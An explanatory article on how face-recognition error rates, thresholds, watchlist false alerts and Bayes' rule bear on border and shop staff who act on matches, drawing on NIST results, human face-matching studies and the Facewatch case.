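# Communicating face-matching error rates to staff who act on the results

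## What a face match is and what the operator is asked to do

Automated face recognition software compares images of faces and reports whether they are likely to show the same person. Border agencies use it to check travellers against their passports, and some shops use it to check people who walk in against a list of those they have banned. When a gate stays shut or an alert sounds, a member of staff, the *operator*, has to decide whether to let the person through, ask for a second document, or go over and speak to them. Many operators have had no training in comparing faces, and few are statisticians. The software is sometimes wrong, and its error rates describe how often it matches two different people and how often it fails to match two images of the same person. Operators need some understanding of these rates to judge how much weight to give a match or an alert.

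### From photograph to declared match

*Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens at an airport e-gate. The traveller lays her passport on a scanner while a camera takes her picture. The software finds the face in each image and turns it into a *template*, a list of numbers that describes the face. It compares the two templates to produce a *similarity score*. This is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space, so arrows that point the same way score 1 and arrows at right angles score 0. The software declares a match if the score is at or above a *threshold* set beforehand, and a non-match if it is below.

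The similarity score is a number on a scale that each supplier sets for itself. It looks like a probability, but a score of 0.35 does not mean a 35 percent chance that the faces belong to one person. The system that Mueller and colleagues used gave scores from about −0.1 to 1 and declared a match above 0.3. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, used a different research system with a threshold of 0.4. A score of 0.35 is a match on the first system but not on the second. The software company Aware describes a third convention in its *Comparison Scores*, where a score of 4 means that one in 10,000 comparisons between different people would score that high, a score of 5 means one in 100,000, and so on. By that definition, nearly half of all comparisons between different people would reach 0.35.

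### Two tasks and two kinds of error

At the passport gate, the traveller claims an identity and the software checks her face against it. This is *verification*, or one-to-one comparison. With a shop watchlist, the customer claims no identity, and the software searches for his face in a list of many people. This is *identification*, or one-to-many comparison.

Both tasks rest on the same pairwise comparison, which can go wrong in two ways. The *false match rate* (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people in which the software declares a match. The *false non-match rate* (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person in which it declares a non-match. Which error harms innocent people depends on the task. At the gate, a false non-match holds up an honest traveller, while a false match lets an impostor travel on somebody else's passport. In the shop,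 a false match sets off an alert about a customer who is not on any list, while a false non-match lets a banned person in unnoticed.

Because of these two errors, a supplier's claim of "99 percent accuracy" gives very little information. Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explained in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that a single percentage cannot describe an algorithm's accuracy because both error rates are needed.

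Identification compares every customer who walks in with every face on the list, so a longer list creates more chances for a false match. Aware gives an extreme example: with a list of one million faces and a threshold at which one comparison in a million produces a false match, every search will produce about one false match. The rate that matters to a shop is therefore the *false alert rate*, the share of people not on the list whose search still produces an alert. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition...* that identification needs a higher threshold than verification to give the same protection against false matches.

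Suppliers' documents also use the terms *false accept rate* and *false reject rate*, which count the same two kinds of error over whole transactions, including retries and failed captures. If a traveller looks away, the gate returns a non-match, and she passes on the second try, there has been one false non-match but no false reject. If the camera never finds her face, there is a false reject without any comparison. Some suppliers don't distinguish these terms from the match rates. ROC's *Face recognition dictionary* (2018), a vendor's glossary, has a single entry for false match rate and false accept rate.

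### Why raising the threshold swaps one error for the other

One small test shows how a threshold works. Hua and colleagues ran 78 pairs of faces through their research system. Pairs of different people scored between −0.12 and 0.39, with an average of 0.15. Pairs of the same person scored between 0.42 and 0.84, with an average of 0.67. The threshold of 0.4 fell between the two ranges, so the system sorted every pair correctly.

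With many more people the gap closes, because some strangers look very alike and some photographs of one person are poor or old. If each set of scores follows a bell curve with the average and standard deviation that Hua and colleagues measured (the standard deviations were 0.11 for different people and 0.10 for the same person), the upper tail of the "different people" curve overlaps the lower tail of the "same person" curve. Any threshold then leaves some pairs of different people above it and some pairs of the same person below it.

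| Threshold | Different people declared a match (FMR) | Same person declared a non-match (FNMR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.6% | 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.07% | 4.5% |

These percentages come from the idealised curves, and good commercial systems do far better on good images. Edakoth and colleagues put the false non-match rate of modern systems below 1 percent at a false match rate under one in a million. Any system whose curves overlap still has the same trade-off. A higher threshold stops more impostors but turns away more honest travellers; in a shop, it produces fewer false alerts but misses more of the people on the list. Better photographs or a better algorithm can separate the curves and lower both error rates together, which changing the threshold cannot do. The curves also differ between groups of people, so one threshold can produce unequal error rates.

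The threshold also determines how much work reaches staff. An older NIST report tied the threshold to the number of false candidates per search that reviewers could handle.

### Why staff are in the loop

Organisations have a person check the software's results to catch errors before anyone acts on them. There is a reasonable case for this. A false match can end in wrongful imprisonment, and Mueller and colleagues note that some of the errors algorithms make are obvious to a human viewer. A person can also use a scar or tattoo that the algorithm may ignore. In some workplaces the software decides and the operator supervises. Border systems, for example, run under staff who can override them, according to *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*. In other workplaces the software only advises and the operator decides.

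Edakoth and colleagues explain why so many of these reviewers are untrained. People are not naturally good at comparing fingerprints or irises, so organisations had to teach their reviewers how to check those matches. Everyone recognises faces, so it seemed that anyone could check a face match. But our everyday experience is mostly with familiar faces. We recognise a friend in a bad photograph because we have seen her in many different conditions. With a stranger, we have only the two images, and *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* links the difference between recognising familiar faces and matching unfamiliar ones to this limit.

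### How well people match unfamiliar faces

In a standard test, the viewer sees two photographs side by side and says whether they show the same person. Hua and colleagues say that untrained people usually get 20 to 30 percent of the answers wrong under favourable laboratory conditions. Someone guessing would get 50 percent wrong.

People's accuracy at matching faces varies a good deal with the test. In *The Kent Face Matching Test*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) gave 60 students two standard tests. The students got 80 percent right on the Glasgow test, whose matching photographs were taken minutes apart with different cameras. They got 66 percent right on the Kent test, which pairs a portrait with a student-card photograph at least three months older. Individual scores ranged from 55 to 100 percent on the Glasgow test and from 40 to 88 percent on the Kent test. More recent groups have averaged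 just under 90 percent on the original Glasgow test, perhaps partly because its pictures have circulated for years.

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested 30 passport officers at their desks in Sydney. The officers had ten seconds to decide whether a photograph on a laptop showed the student standing in front of them. They rejected 6 percent of the valid photographs and accepted 14 percent of the fraudulent ones. The photographs were only days old, and each "impostor" photograph came from a pool of about 17 students of the same sex. A real impostor should be harder to spot, because he can choose a document whose owner resembles him. The officers did no better than the general population on the Glasgow test, scoring 79.2 percent against a norm of 81.3 percent. Years in the job made no measurable difference. White and colleagues suggest that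 officers learn little from experience because they rarely find out whether a decision was right.

Wirth and Carbon found that German passport officers outperformed novices, but officers with longer service did worse than newer colleagues, so the advantage may have come from their initial training. White, Guilbert and colleagues (2022), in *GFMT2*, cite a meta-analysis of 29 studies in which half of the tests showed no difference between professionals and the public. Forensic facial examiners and "super-recognisers", people with exceptional natural ability, however, reliably outperform novices. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, put the gain from training courses lasting hours or days at only around 6 percent, or nothing.

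Working conditions make matching harder. Passport control may aim to process each passenger within 40 to 70 seconds, and people match faces less accurately when hurried. Impostors are also rare, and people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, cited by Mueller and colleagues, participants missed 25% of mismatches when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when a tenth were. Reviewing search results can be even harder. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, passport officers had to find the right face, if it was there, in a list of candidates returned by commercial software. They made errors on about half the lists, no better than students, though they reviewed about 60 such lists a day at work.

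### Sensitivity and criterion

A percentage of correct answers mixes up two things: how well someone can tell the same face from a different one, and how ready that person is to say "same" when unsure. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions under uncertainty, separates them. It starts from two rates. A *hit* is a same-person pair that the viewer calls "same", and a *false alarm* is a different-person pair that the viewer also calls "same". (The false alarm rate is the human counterpart of the FMR, and the hit rate is the counterpart of one minus the FNMR.) From these come *sensitivity*, written d', and *criterion*, written c:

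d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A d' of 0 means the viewer cannot tell the pairs apart at all. A negative c means the viewer leans towards answering "same", and a positive c means they lean towards "different".

| Viewers | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
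|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Glasgow test | 82% | 22% | 1.69 | −0.07 |
| Invented viewer, readier to say "same" | 91% | 36% | 1.70 | −0.49 |
| Students, Kent test | 66% | 34% | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Sydney passport officers, live test | 94% | 14% | 2.64 | −0.24 |

For the first row, z(82%) is 0.92 and z(22%) is −0.77. The difference is 1.69, and half the sum with its sign reversed is −0.07. The invented viewer in the second row tells faces apart as well as the students do but says "same" more readily. She wrongly turns away half as many honest people and lets in far more impostors, as a machine does when its threshold is lowered. The officers' high d' is largely due to an easy test and does not show that they were better than the students.

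The pairs an operator sees are unlikely to be average ones, because the software has already sorted them. Edakoth and colleagues showed 801 untrained reviewers pairs of different people whom commercial algorithms would wrongly match at various thresholds, without telling them what the algorithm had decided. When pairs passed only the looser thresholds (false match rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000), the reviewers called 8.5 percent of them the same person, and d' was 1.81. When pairs passed much stricter thresholds (between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million), the reviewers called 21 percent the same person, and d' fell to 1.24. A strict threshold therefore leaves fewer false matches, but the ones that remain are harder for people to catch. The reviewers also recognised only 67 percent of the true matches, although some of their caution may have come from the design, in which nine of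 every twelve pairs showed different people.

### Automation bias, complacency and disuse

Unlike the viewers described so far, an operator usually knows the machine's result. Psychologists studying aircraft cockpits and industrial plants had already named the errors that can follow. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley separated *misuse*, relying on automation too much, from *disuse*, relying on it too little. Lee and See give an example of each in *Trust in Automation* (2004). The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

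Overreliance comes in two forms. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of making one's own check, as when the gate reports a match and the officer waves an impostor through without properly comparing the faces. *Complacency* is a failure to keep watch because the machine normally detects problems. A guard who stops looking at the door because he expects the system to alert him will miss the banned customer whom the system missed. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they do for a guard who also answers customers' questions and watches the tills.

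Disuse at a passport desk means overruling software that is usually right. For instance, an officer might send a traveller to secondary inspection because her hair has changed, even though the software has correctly matched her. In face-matching experiments, some people have both accepted the software's errors and overturned its correct decisions in the same session, so simply telling staff to trust it more, or less, would address one fault but risk worsening the other.

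## Finding the error rates of the system as installed

How far an operator should rely on the software depends on how often it is wrong at the gate or shop where it is installed. A buyer can ask the supplier, but some suppliers give only a ranking or a single percentage. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm had come first in most categories of NIST's one-to-many test, including searches of 12 million police photographs. On visa and border photographs, it made over 40 percent fewer errors than the version submitted in 2025. The announcement gives no error rate or threshold, so a buyer can't tell whether errors fell from 10 percent to 6 or from 0.1 percent to 0.06.

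### What to ask the supplier

The answers in this table are invented, for a shop with a watchlist of 1,000 faces.

| Question | A usable answer |
|---|---|
| Which algorithm and version will we run? | Version 5.2, the same one NIST tested in March |
| What is the threshold, and who can change it? | 0.62 on our scale; only your head office can change it |
| What are the FMR and FNMR at that threshold? | FMR one in a million, FNMR 4% |
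| How much testing do those rates rest on? | FMR: 5 million comparisons among 20,000 people; FNMR: 3,000 people |
| Whose faces? | UK adults, with separate rates by sex, age and ethnic group |
| Which cameras and photographs? | Cameras above shop doors, compared with stills from CCTV |
| What else does the figure include? | Nothing: software only, one attempt, no human review |

The version matters because algorithms have improved so much. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) shows how four of them scored two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 both found a strong match, with a score that fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people would reach. One from 2014 gave a score that 48 percent of such comparisons would reach. A shop still running an old version can't assume that its supplier's latest test result applies. The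 tested algorithm also may not be on sale, since NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* describes tests of prototypes as well as commercial products.

For a watchlist, the buyer should also ask whether the quoted rate comes from a search with a threshold. A detective may want to see the eight most similar faces, however low their scores. Every search then returns somebody, so the software's false alert rate is 100 percent, as Grother points out. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) calls this "investigation" and distinguishes it from "identification", where the system returns only faces that reach the threshold. Investigation misses fewer people, because the right face can appear among the candidates even with a weak score. A shop that wants automatic alerts needs the miss rate for identification and the false alert rate at the same threshold. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition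 algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that an earlier Idemia algorithm correctly matched 99.88 percent of faces in a test with 12 million mugshots, but that figure alone doesn't show how many innocent people would set off an alert.

### Where the best algorithms stand

NIST's current programme is the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Its one-to-one table listed 451 algorithms in October 2026, one per developer, according to Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a summary by a participating supplier. For each kind of photograph, NIST fixes the FMR and reports the FNMR. It pairs photographs of different people only if they are of the same sex, which makes the test harder than fully random pairing would.

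| Photographs compared | FMR | Lowest FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in a million | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with head angles at least 45° apart | 1 in a million | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in a million | 0.28% | 4.70% |
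| Border photo and kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

With visa and border photographs, the best algorithm fails to match about one honest traveller in 700. With kiosk photographs, which a machine takes without supervision, the best algorithm fails on about one in 30 and the median algorithm on about one in eight. The kiosk failure rates are higher even though they were measured at a more lenient setting, which allows ten times as many false matches.

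The gap between suppliers also depends on the photographs. The median algorithm makes about twice as many errors as the best on mugshots but 17 times as many on pairs of border photographs, so a good mugshot result is weak evidence of performance at a border. A low-ranked algorithm may still be good enough. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes one that came 112th on border photographs in an earlier edition, with an FNMR of 1.08 percent at an FMR of one in a million. That might be adequate for a gate with staff nearby.

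### From test photographs to the camera on site

The US National Academies caution that accuracy falls sharply when the photography is not standardised or the subject does not cooperate, and that any accuracy figure needs to come with a description of how the photographs were taken. Grother calls the conditions in which an algorithm should work its "capture envelope". In his example, the head may turn or nod by no more than about 5 degrees and tilt sideways by no more than 8. A customer looking down at her phone is well outside these limits.

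Poor light, an awkward pose or an old photograph usually makes two images of the same person look less alike, which lowers the similarity score and raises the FNMR. A photograph's age alone does little harm to the best results for adults, as the 12-year mugshots show, but children's faces change faster. In Grother's study of searches for people whose stored photograph dated from their early teens, one algorithm missed 15.5 percent of the women and 22.3 percent of the men ten years later. Some other algorithms did much better.

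Bad images can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows that very low-resolution images of different people can produce high scores, and that both the FMR and the FNMR rise as the head turns away from the camera. A shop with a distant camera could therefore get more false alerts than its supplier promised, even if nobody has changed the threshold.

Edakoth and colleagues explain that ISO/IEC 19795-1, the international standard for testing biometric systems, divides a system into data capture, signal processing, data storage, comparison and decision. NIST's laboratory results leave out data capture by the buyer's own camera, because NIST runs the algorithms on stored photographs. An older NIST test of one-to-many search also left out video and border gates with human operators. NIST has since added a test of uncooperative people in video, whose results should be more relevant to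 a shop than a mugshot ranking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts errors at about one in 1,000 in controlled settings, but describes accuracy on surveillance images as much lower and harder to measure.

The buyer can measure some of these error rates directly. At a gate, staff can count the travellers whom the software refused but whose identity they then confirmed by other means. Misses are harder to count in a shop, because a banned customer whom the system misses leaves no record. The shop can instead add volunteers to the watchlist, have them walk in at busy and quiet times, with and without hats, and count how often the alert fails to sound.

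### How a watchlist multiplies false matches

Suppose a visitor who is not on the list enters a shop with N faces on its watchlist. The chance that one comparison avoids a false match is 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all N avoid one is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times. An alert sounds in all other cases, so:

false alert rate = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With an FMR of one in a million and N = 1,000 faces, this comes to 0.1 percent, or about one false alert for every 1,000 people. When the result is small, multiplying the FMR by N gives nearly the same answer.

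| FMR | 100 faces on the list | 1,000 faces | 10,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The shortcut fails at the top right of the table, where searches produce an average of one false match, but 37 percent produce none and some produce several.

Real comparisons are not fully independent, because some people's faces or photographs resemble many others. If a few visitors account for most of the false matches, fewer people set off an alert than the formula predicts, but those few may do so repeatedly. A regular customer who looks like someone on the list and triggers an alert on Monday will probably trigger another on Tuesday. "One in 1,000" is an average over all visitors, and his own risk is much higher.

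The formula also needs an FMR that fits the shop. If most of the people on the list and most of the customers are young men, the typical comparison is between two young men. An FMR from a test that mixed all ages and both sexes will be too low for that shop. FMRs also differ between other demographic groups, and poor camera images can raise the rate further. It is best to treat the 0.1 percent as a forecast and check it against the alerts the shop actually receives.

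### Impostors who choose their document

A passport gate makes only one comparison per attempt, so its error rate does not depend on the length of a list. But the false match rate (FMR) measures how often the gate accepts a person who presents a randomly chosen stranger's document, and a sensible impostor will look for a document whose owner resembles him.

The watchlist formula gives a rough estimate of how much an impostor gains by choosing a passport whose photograph looks like him. Suppose he can get any one of 1,000 passports and has software similar to the gate's. He compares his face with all 1,000 photographs and takes the best match to the airport. At an FMR of one in 10,000, a random passport would work 0.01 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 would work is 9.5 percent. At an FMR of one in a million, that chance is still 0.1 percent, a thousand times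 the advertised rate.

An impostor who looks like his brother may be able to pass as him without using any software. Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for unlocking a phone with Face ID, but Grother quotes Apple's warning that the probability is higher for twins, for siblings who look like the owner, and for children under 13. Twins, triplets and larger sets made up 3.2 percent of US births in 2022. Test designers may leave twins out, as Edakoth and colleagues did when they selected face pairs for their reviewers.

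Grother describes another attack, which uses a *morph*, an image that blends two faces and resembles both. Where applicants supply their own photographs, an accomplice can use the morph to apply for a genuine passport, and the attacker then travels on it. An ordinary FMR does not cover this attack, because the photograph partly shows the impostor. Border agencies therefore need to ask for separate results on lookalikes and morphs.

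### How many trials a claim needs

A supplier may report that its system made no false matches in testing. How much this shows depends on the size of the test. If the true FMR is p, the chance of seeing no false match in n independent comparisons is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. So after n comparisons without a false match, one can be 95 percent confident only that the true FMR is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

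To support a claimed false match rate of one in a million, a supplier needs about three million independent comparisons without a false match. After only a thousand such comparisons, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. The same applies to an on-site trial. If 300 honest travellers pass through a gate and the software matches them all, its FNMR could still be 1 percent. If 3,000 visitors enter a shop without a false alert, the false alert rate could still be one in 1,000.

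Three million comparisons may come from only about 2,450 people, since that many people form three million different pairs. Each face then appears in 2,449 of them, so one unusual face or bad photograph can affect the result many times. If each person appeared in only one pair, three million pairs would require six million people. Edakoth and colleagues set thresholds for four algorithms using photographs of 2,091 people, who can form only about 2.2 million pairs. For each algorithm, a rate of one in a million therefore rests on roughly the two highest-scoring pairs of strangers. That was adequate for choosing difficult pairs to show reviewers, but it would be weak support for a supplier's guarantee.

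When a test does find errors, the measured rate still needs a margin, because the true rate may be higher. NIST's *Ongoing MINEX Evaluation Results* explains that in a fingerprint evaluation with 125,000 comparisons of matching prints, the measured false non-match rate (FNMR) had to be below 0.954 percent to give 95 percent certainty that the true rate was below 1 percent. A test with only a few hundred comparisons would need a far wider margin.

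### Facewatch's 99.98 percent

Facewatch supplies live face recognition to more than 125 British retail businesses. Facewatch (2023) claimed an accuracy of 99.87 percent "in live conditions", and the company now advertises 99.98 percent. According to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter*, the newer figure covers two algorithms and a human check, up to the point when the alert reaches the shop worker's device. It excludes what the worker does next, which Facewatch and Sainsbury's blamed when a London store wrongly ejected a customer in August 2026.

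Facewatch says the 99.98 percent figure comes from live retail testing, according to IBTimes UK's *Supermarket Chain Suspends Live Facial Recognition Scanners After AI Wrongly Brands Customer*. The company describes the remaining 0.02 percent as a "tolerance band" that additional checks should filter out before an alert reaches staff, not as a rate of misidentification.

Parts of this are reasonable. A test in working shops is more relevant than one on mugshots. It also makes sense to measure the software and the reviewer together, since an innocent customer is safe if either one stops the alert. Even untrained reviewers caught most of the false matches that Edakoth and colleagues showed them.

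A second algorithm should also help, but less than multiplying the two FMRs would suggest. Edakoth and colleagues picked the three highest-scoring pairs of strangers in the strictest band for each of their four algorithms. Three pairs were each picked for two algorithms. With millions of comparisons to choose from, this overlap would be very unlikely if the algorithms made their mistakes independently.

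However, the two accounts of the 0.02 percent are hard to reconcile. If Facewatch measured it after the human check, in the alerts sent to the worker's device, the remaining errors reach the shop. If further checks remove those errors, Facewatch must have measured the 99.98 percent before those checks, so it is not the accuracy of the alerts that staff receive.

The larger difficulty is that it is unclear what the 99.98 percent accuracy figure is a percentage of. Facewatch sent 297,433 alerts to British retailers between January and June 2026. If 0.02 percent of those alerts were wrong, the whole network would have had about 60 false alerts in six months. If the 0.02 percent refers to visitors scanned, a single supermarket with 5,000 visitors a day would get one false alert every day. If "accurate" means the right outcome for each visitor, alert or no alert, the figure could be almost meaningless,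 because where one visitor in 5,000 is on the watchlist, a system that never sounded an alert would also be 99.98 percent accurate.

None of these readings gives the FNMR, so a shop manager can't work out how many banned people walk past the camera undetected. Facewatch could resolve most of the uncertainty by publishing four counts from its live tests: unlisted visitors scanned, false alerts among them, listed people who walked in, and listed people the system missed. The amount of testing need not be an obstacle, since by the rule of three, 15,000 unlisted visitors without a false alert would support a false alert rate below one in 5,000.

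## Turning error rates into the chance that an alert is right

When an alert sounds, the guard wants to know whether the customer at the door is the person on the list. For that he needs the share of alerts that are right, which depends on how many listed people come in as well as on the false alert rate. The false alert rate alone is not enough because it is the share of unlisted visitors who trigger an alert, and the guard does not know whether this customer is listed.

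Most alerts can be wrong even when the false alert rate is low. The privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch reports that in February 2020 police cameras at Oxford Circus in London scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one genuine one. The false alert rate was 0.08 percent (seven in 8,600), but only one alert in eight was right. The group complains that the Metropolitan Police's choice of the first measure makes the system look much more accurate than it is. The measure is a standard one, though, and the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* also divides false alerts by the number of people who pass the camera. It is useful to a pedestrian who wants to know the risk of a mistaken alert, but an officer about to stop somebody needs to know what share of alerts are right.

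### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule connects the two. Let L mean that a visitor is on the list and A that an alert sounds. P(A | L) is the probability of an alert given that the visitor is listed, and P(L | A) is the probability that the visitor is listed given an alert. There are two ways to work out the probability that a visitor is listed and also sets off an alert:

P(L and A) = P(L) × P(A | L)

P(L and A) = P(A) × P(L | A)

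Both give the same number, so the right-hand sides are equal. Dividing by P(A) gives Bayes' rule:

P(L | A) = P(L) × P(A | L) / P(A)

Every alert comes from either a listed or an unlisted visitor, so P(A) is the sum of two parts:

P(A) = P(L) × P(A | L) + P(not L) × P(A | not L)

P(L), the share of visitors who are on the list, is the *base rate*. Suppose a shop has 5,000 visitors a day, and 4 of them are on its watchlist of 1,000 faces. The base rate is 0.0008. The system misses 10 percent of listed visitors, so P(A | L) is 0.9. Its FMR is one in a million, which for a list of this length means a false alert rate of 0.001. Then:

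P(L | A) = (0.0008 × 0.9) / (0.0008 × 0.9 + 0.9992 × 0.001) = 0.42

Only 42 percent of the alerts are right, despite the very low FMR, because 1,249 unlisted visitors come in for every listed one.

### The same sum in counts

The calculation is easier to follow with whole numbers. Ten days at the shop look like this:

| Visits in ten days | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By people on the list | 36 | 4 | 40 |
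| By people not on the list | 50 | 49,910 | 49,960 |
| All visits | 86 | 49,914 | 50,000 |

Of 86 alerts, 36 are right. Psychologists call counts like these *natural frequencies*, because an observer would get them by tallying events as they happen. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) gives the example of a physician in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people, of whom 10 had a certain disease. Eight of those 10 had a particular symptom, and so did 95 of the 990 healthy people. When a new patient has the symptom, she needs only the two symptom counts to work out the chance of disease, which is 8 out of 8 + 95. She doesn't need to consider the base rate separately, because the counts already include it.

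A shop manager who keeps a tally of right and wrong alerts is in the same position. She doesn't need the FMR or the number of listed visitors, but she needs to find out which alerts were right by some means other than looking at the face again. If a customer walks out, she may never know whether that alert was right.

The 42 percent applies to this shop on ordinary days. On a Saturday with 10,000 visitors, of whom still only four are listed, false alerts double and right alerts stay the same, so 26 percent of alerts are right. Even when an alert is right, staff can still approach the wrong customer. In January 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle ordered Warren Rajah out of the shop. Facewatch later confirmed that he had never been on its database, and IBTimes UK reports that the explanation was human error.

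### What a refusal means at the passport gate

At a gate, the officer acts on refusals. Suppose 10,000 travellers use the gate, 10 of them impostors, and the software has a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1 percent and a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 2 percent.

| Travellers | Refused | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostors | about 10 | about 0 | 10 |
| Honest travellers | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |
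| All | 210 | 9,790 | 10,000 |

About one in 21 refused travellers is an impostor, so an officer who treated every refused traveller as a suspect would be wrong about 20 times out of 21. A refusal is still useful, because it raises the chance that the traveller is an impostor from one in 1,000 to about one in 21.

Nearly all the wrong refusals come from false non-matches. Even if the FMR fell to zero, only 10 of the 210 refusals would be impostors. Halving the FNMR to 1 percent would cut the total to 110 refusals, 10 of them impostors. An agency that wants a larger share of its refusals to be correct should therefore reduce false non-matches by improving the photographs and the lighting.

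The table assumes that impostors carry randomly chosen passports. If each had used the best match from 1,000 passports, as in the earlier estimate, about 63 percent would get through at this FMR. The gate would then stop about four of the ten impostors, and only one refusal in 55 would be correct. The change among acceptances would be much larger, from one impostor in about a million to one in about 1,550.

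Gigerenzer and Hoffrage give a shortcut for this calculation, which is to divide the base rate by the false alarm rate. At the gate, 0.1 percent divided by 2 percent is one in 20, very close to the result of the full calculation. The shortcut works when the target is rare, the system nearly always detects it, and false alarms far outnumber correct alerts. In the shop it gives 80 percent, almost double the correct figure, because correct alerts there are nearly as common as false alarms.

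### Base-rate neglect

Most people given an error rate overestimate the chance that an alarm is right. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite an earlier study that gave physicians a problem about breast cancer testing. In the problem, one woman in 100 had cancer, the test detected 80 percent of cancers, and it gave a false alarm for just under 10 percent of healthy women. A woman with a positive test therefore had a 7.8 percent chance of cancer, but 95 of 100 physicians estimated it at between 70 and 80 percent.

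Psychologists call this *base-rate neglect*. The physicians' answers were close to the detection rate, as if the rarity of the disease made no difference. A guard making the same mistake would reason that because the system catches 90 percent of listed people, a customer it flags is 90 percent likely to be listed. A passport officer would be almost certain that every traveller the gate refuses is an impostor, because the gate stops 99.9 percent of impostors who carry a random passport.

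### When nobody knows how many listed people come in

The shop's answer depends on a number that its manager can only guess at before the system is running. This is how the result moves:

| Listed visitors a day | Right alerts in ten days | False alerts in ten days | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 2 | 18 | 50 | 26% |
| 4 | 36 | 50 | 42% |
| 8 | 72 | 50 | 59% |
| 16 | 144 | 50 | 74% |

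If there were 5 impostors at the gate instead of 10, 1 refusal in 41 would be right, and if there were 20, 1 in 11 would be. A border agency may be less sure of its base rate than a shop, because its count of caught impostors leaves out those who got through.

A single figure would hide the uncertainty about how many listed people come in. It is better to calculate the result for a believable low and high value, and to state the assumption with it: "If between two and eight listed people come in each day, 26 to 59 of every 100 alerts will be right." If the FMR could also be half or double the supplier's figure, the range widens to between 15 and 74 in 100. The two ends are less likely than the middle, since each requires both guesses to be wrong in ways that push the result in the same direction.

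Once the system is running, the shop can narrow the range by counting how many of its alerts prove right. If 36 of the first 86 do, the standard 95 percent interval for the long-run share of correct alerts is 32 to 52 percent. The interval would be wider if a few regular customers caused many of the false alerts, because repeated alerts about one person add little new information.

Small tallies give only a very rough estimate of the share of alerts that are right. At Oxford Circus, one of eight alerts was genuine, and the confidence interval for that share runs from below 1 percent to 53 percent. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* describes a Home Office immigration trial that counted about 7,500 faces, two interventions and no incorrect alerts. By the rule of three, this supports a false alert rate below 0.04 percent, well below the trial's target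 of 0.1 percent. But if both interventions followed correct alerts, the share of alerts that were right rests on two cases, and a system whose alerts were right only 22 percent of the time would still get two out of two in about one trial in 20.

### How much counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested whether people reason better with counts than with percentages. They gave 60 students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule, 15 problems like the one about breast cancer. Each student solved every problem once with percentages and once with counts, in different sessions. An answer counted as correct only if the number was exact and the written working showed a valid method. The students answered 16 percent of the problems correctly with percentages and 46 percent with counts.

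The students also got a shorter version of each problem, with some of the figures already combined. It gave the number of people with a positive test and the number with both a positive test and the disease. They got 28 percent right with percentages and only 50 percent right with counts, even though the counts version just required putting one count over the other.

Professionals also benefit from counts. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, managers answered correctly 19.7 percent of the time with percentages and 38.8 percent with counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that physicians given counts answered correctly 46 percent of the time.

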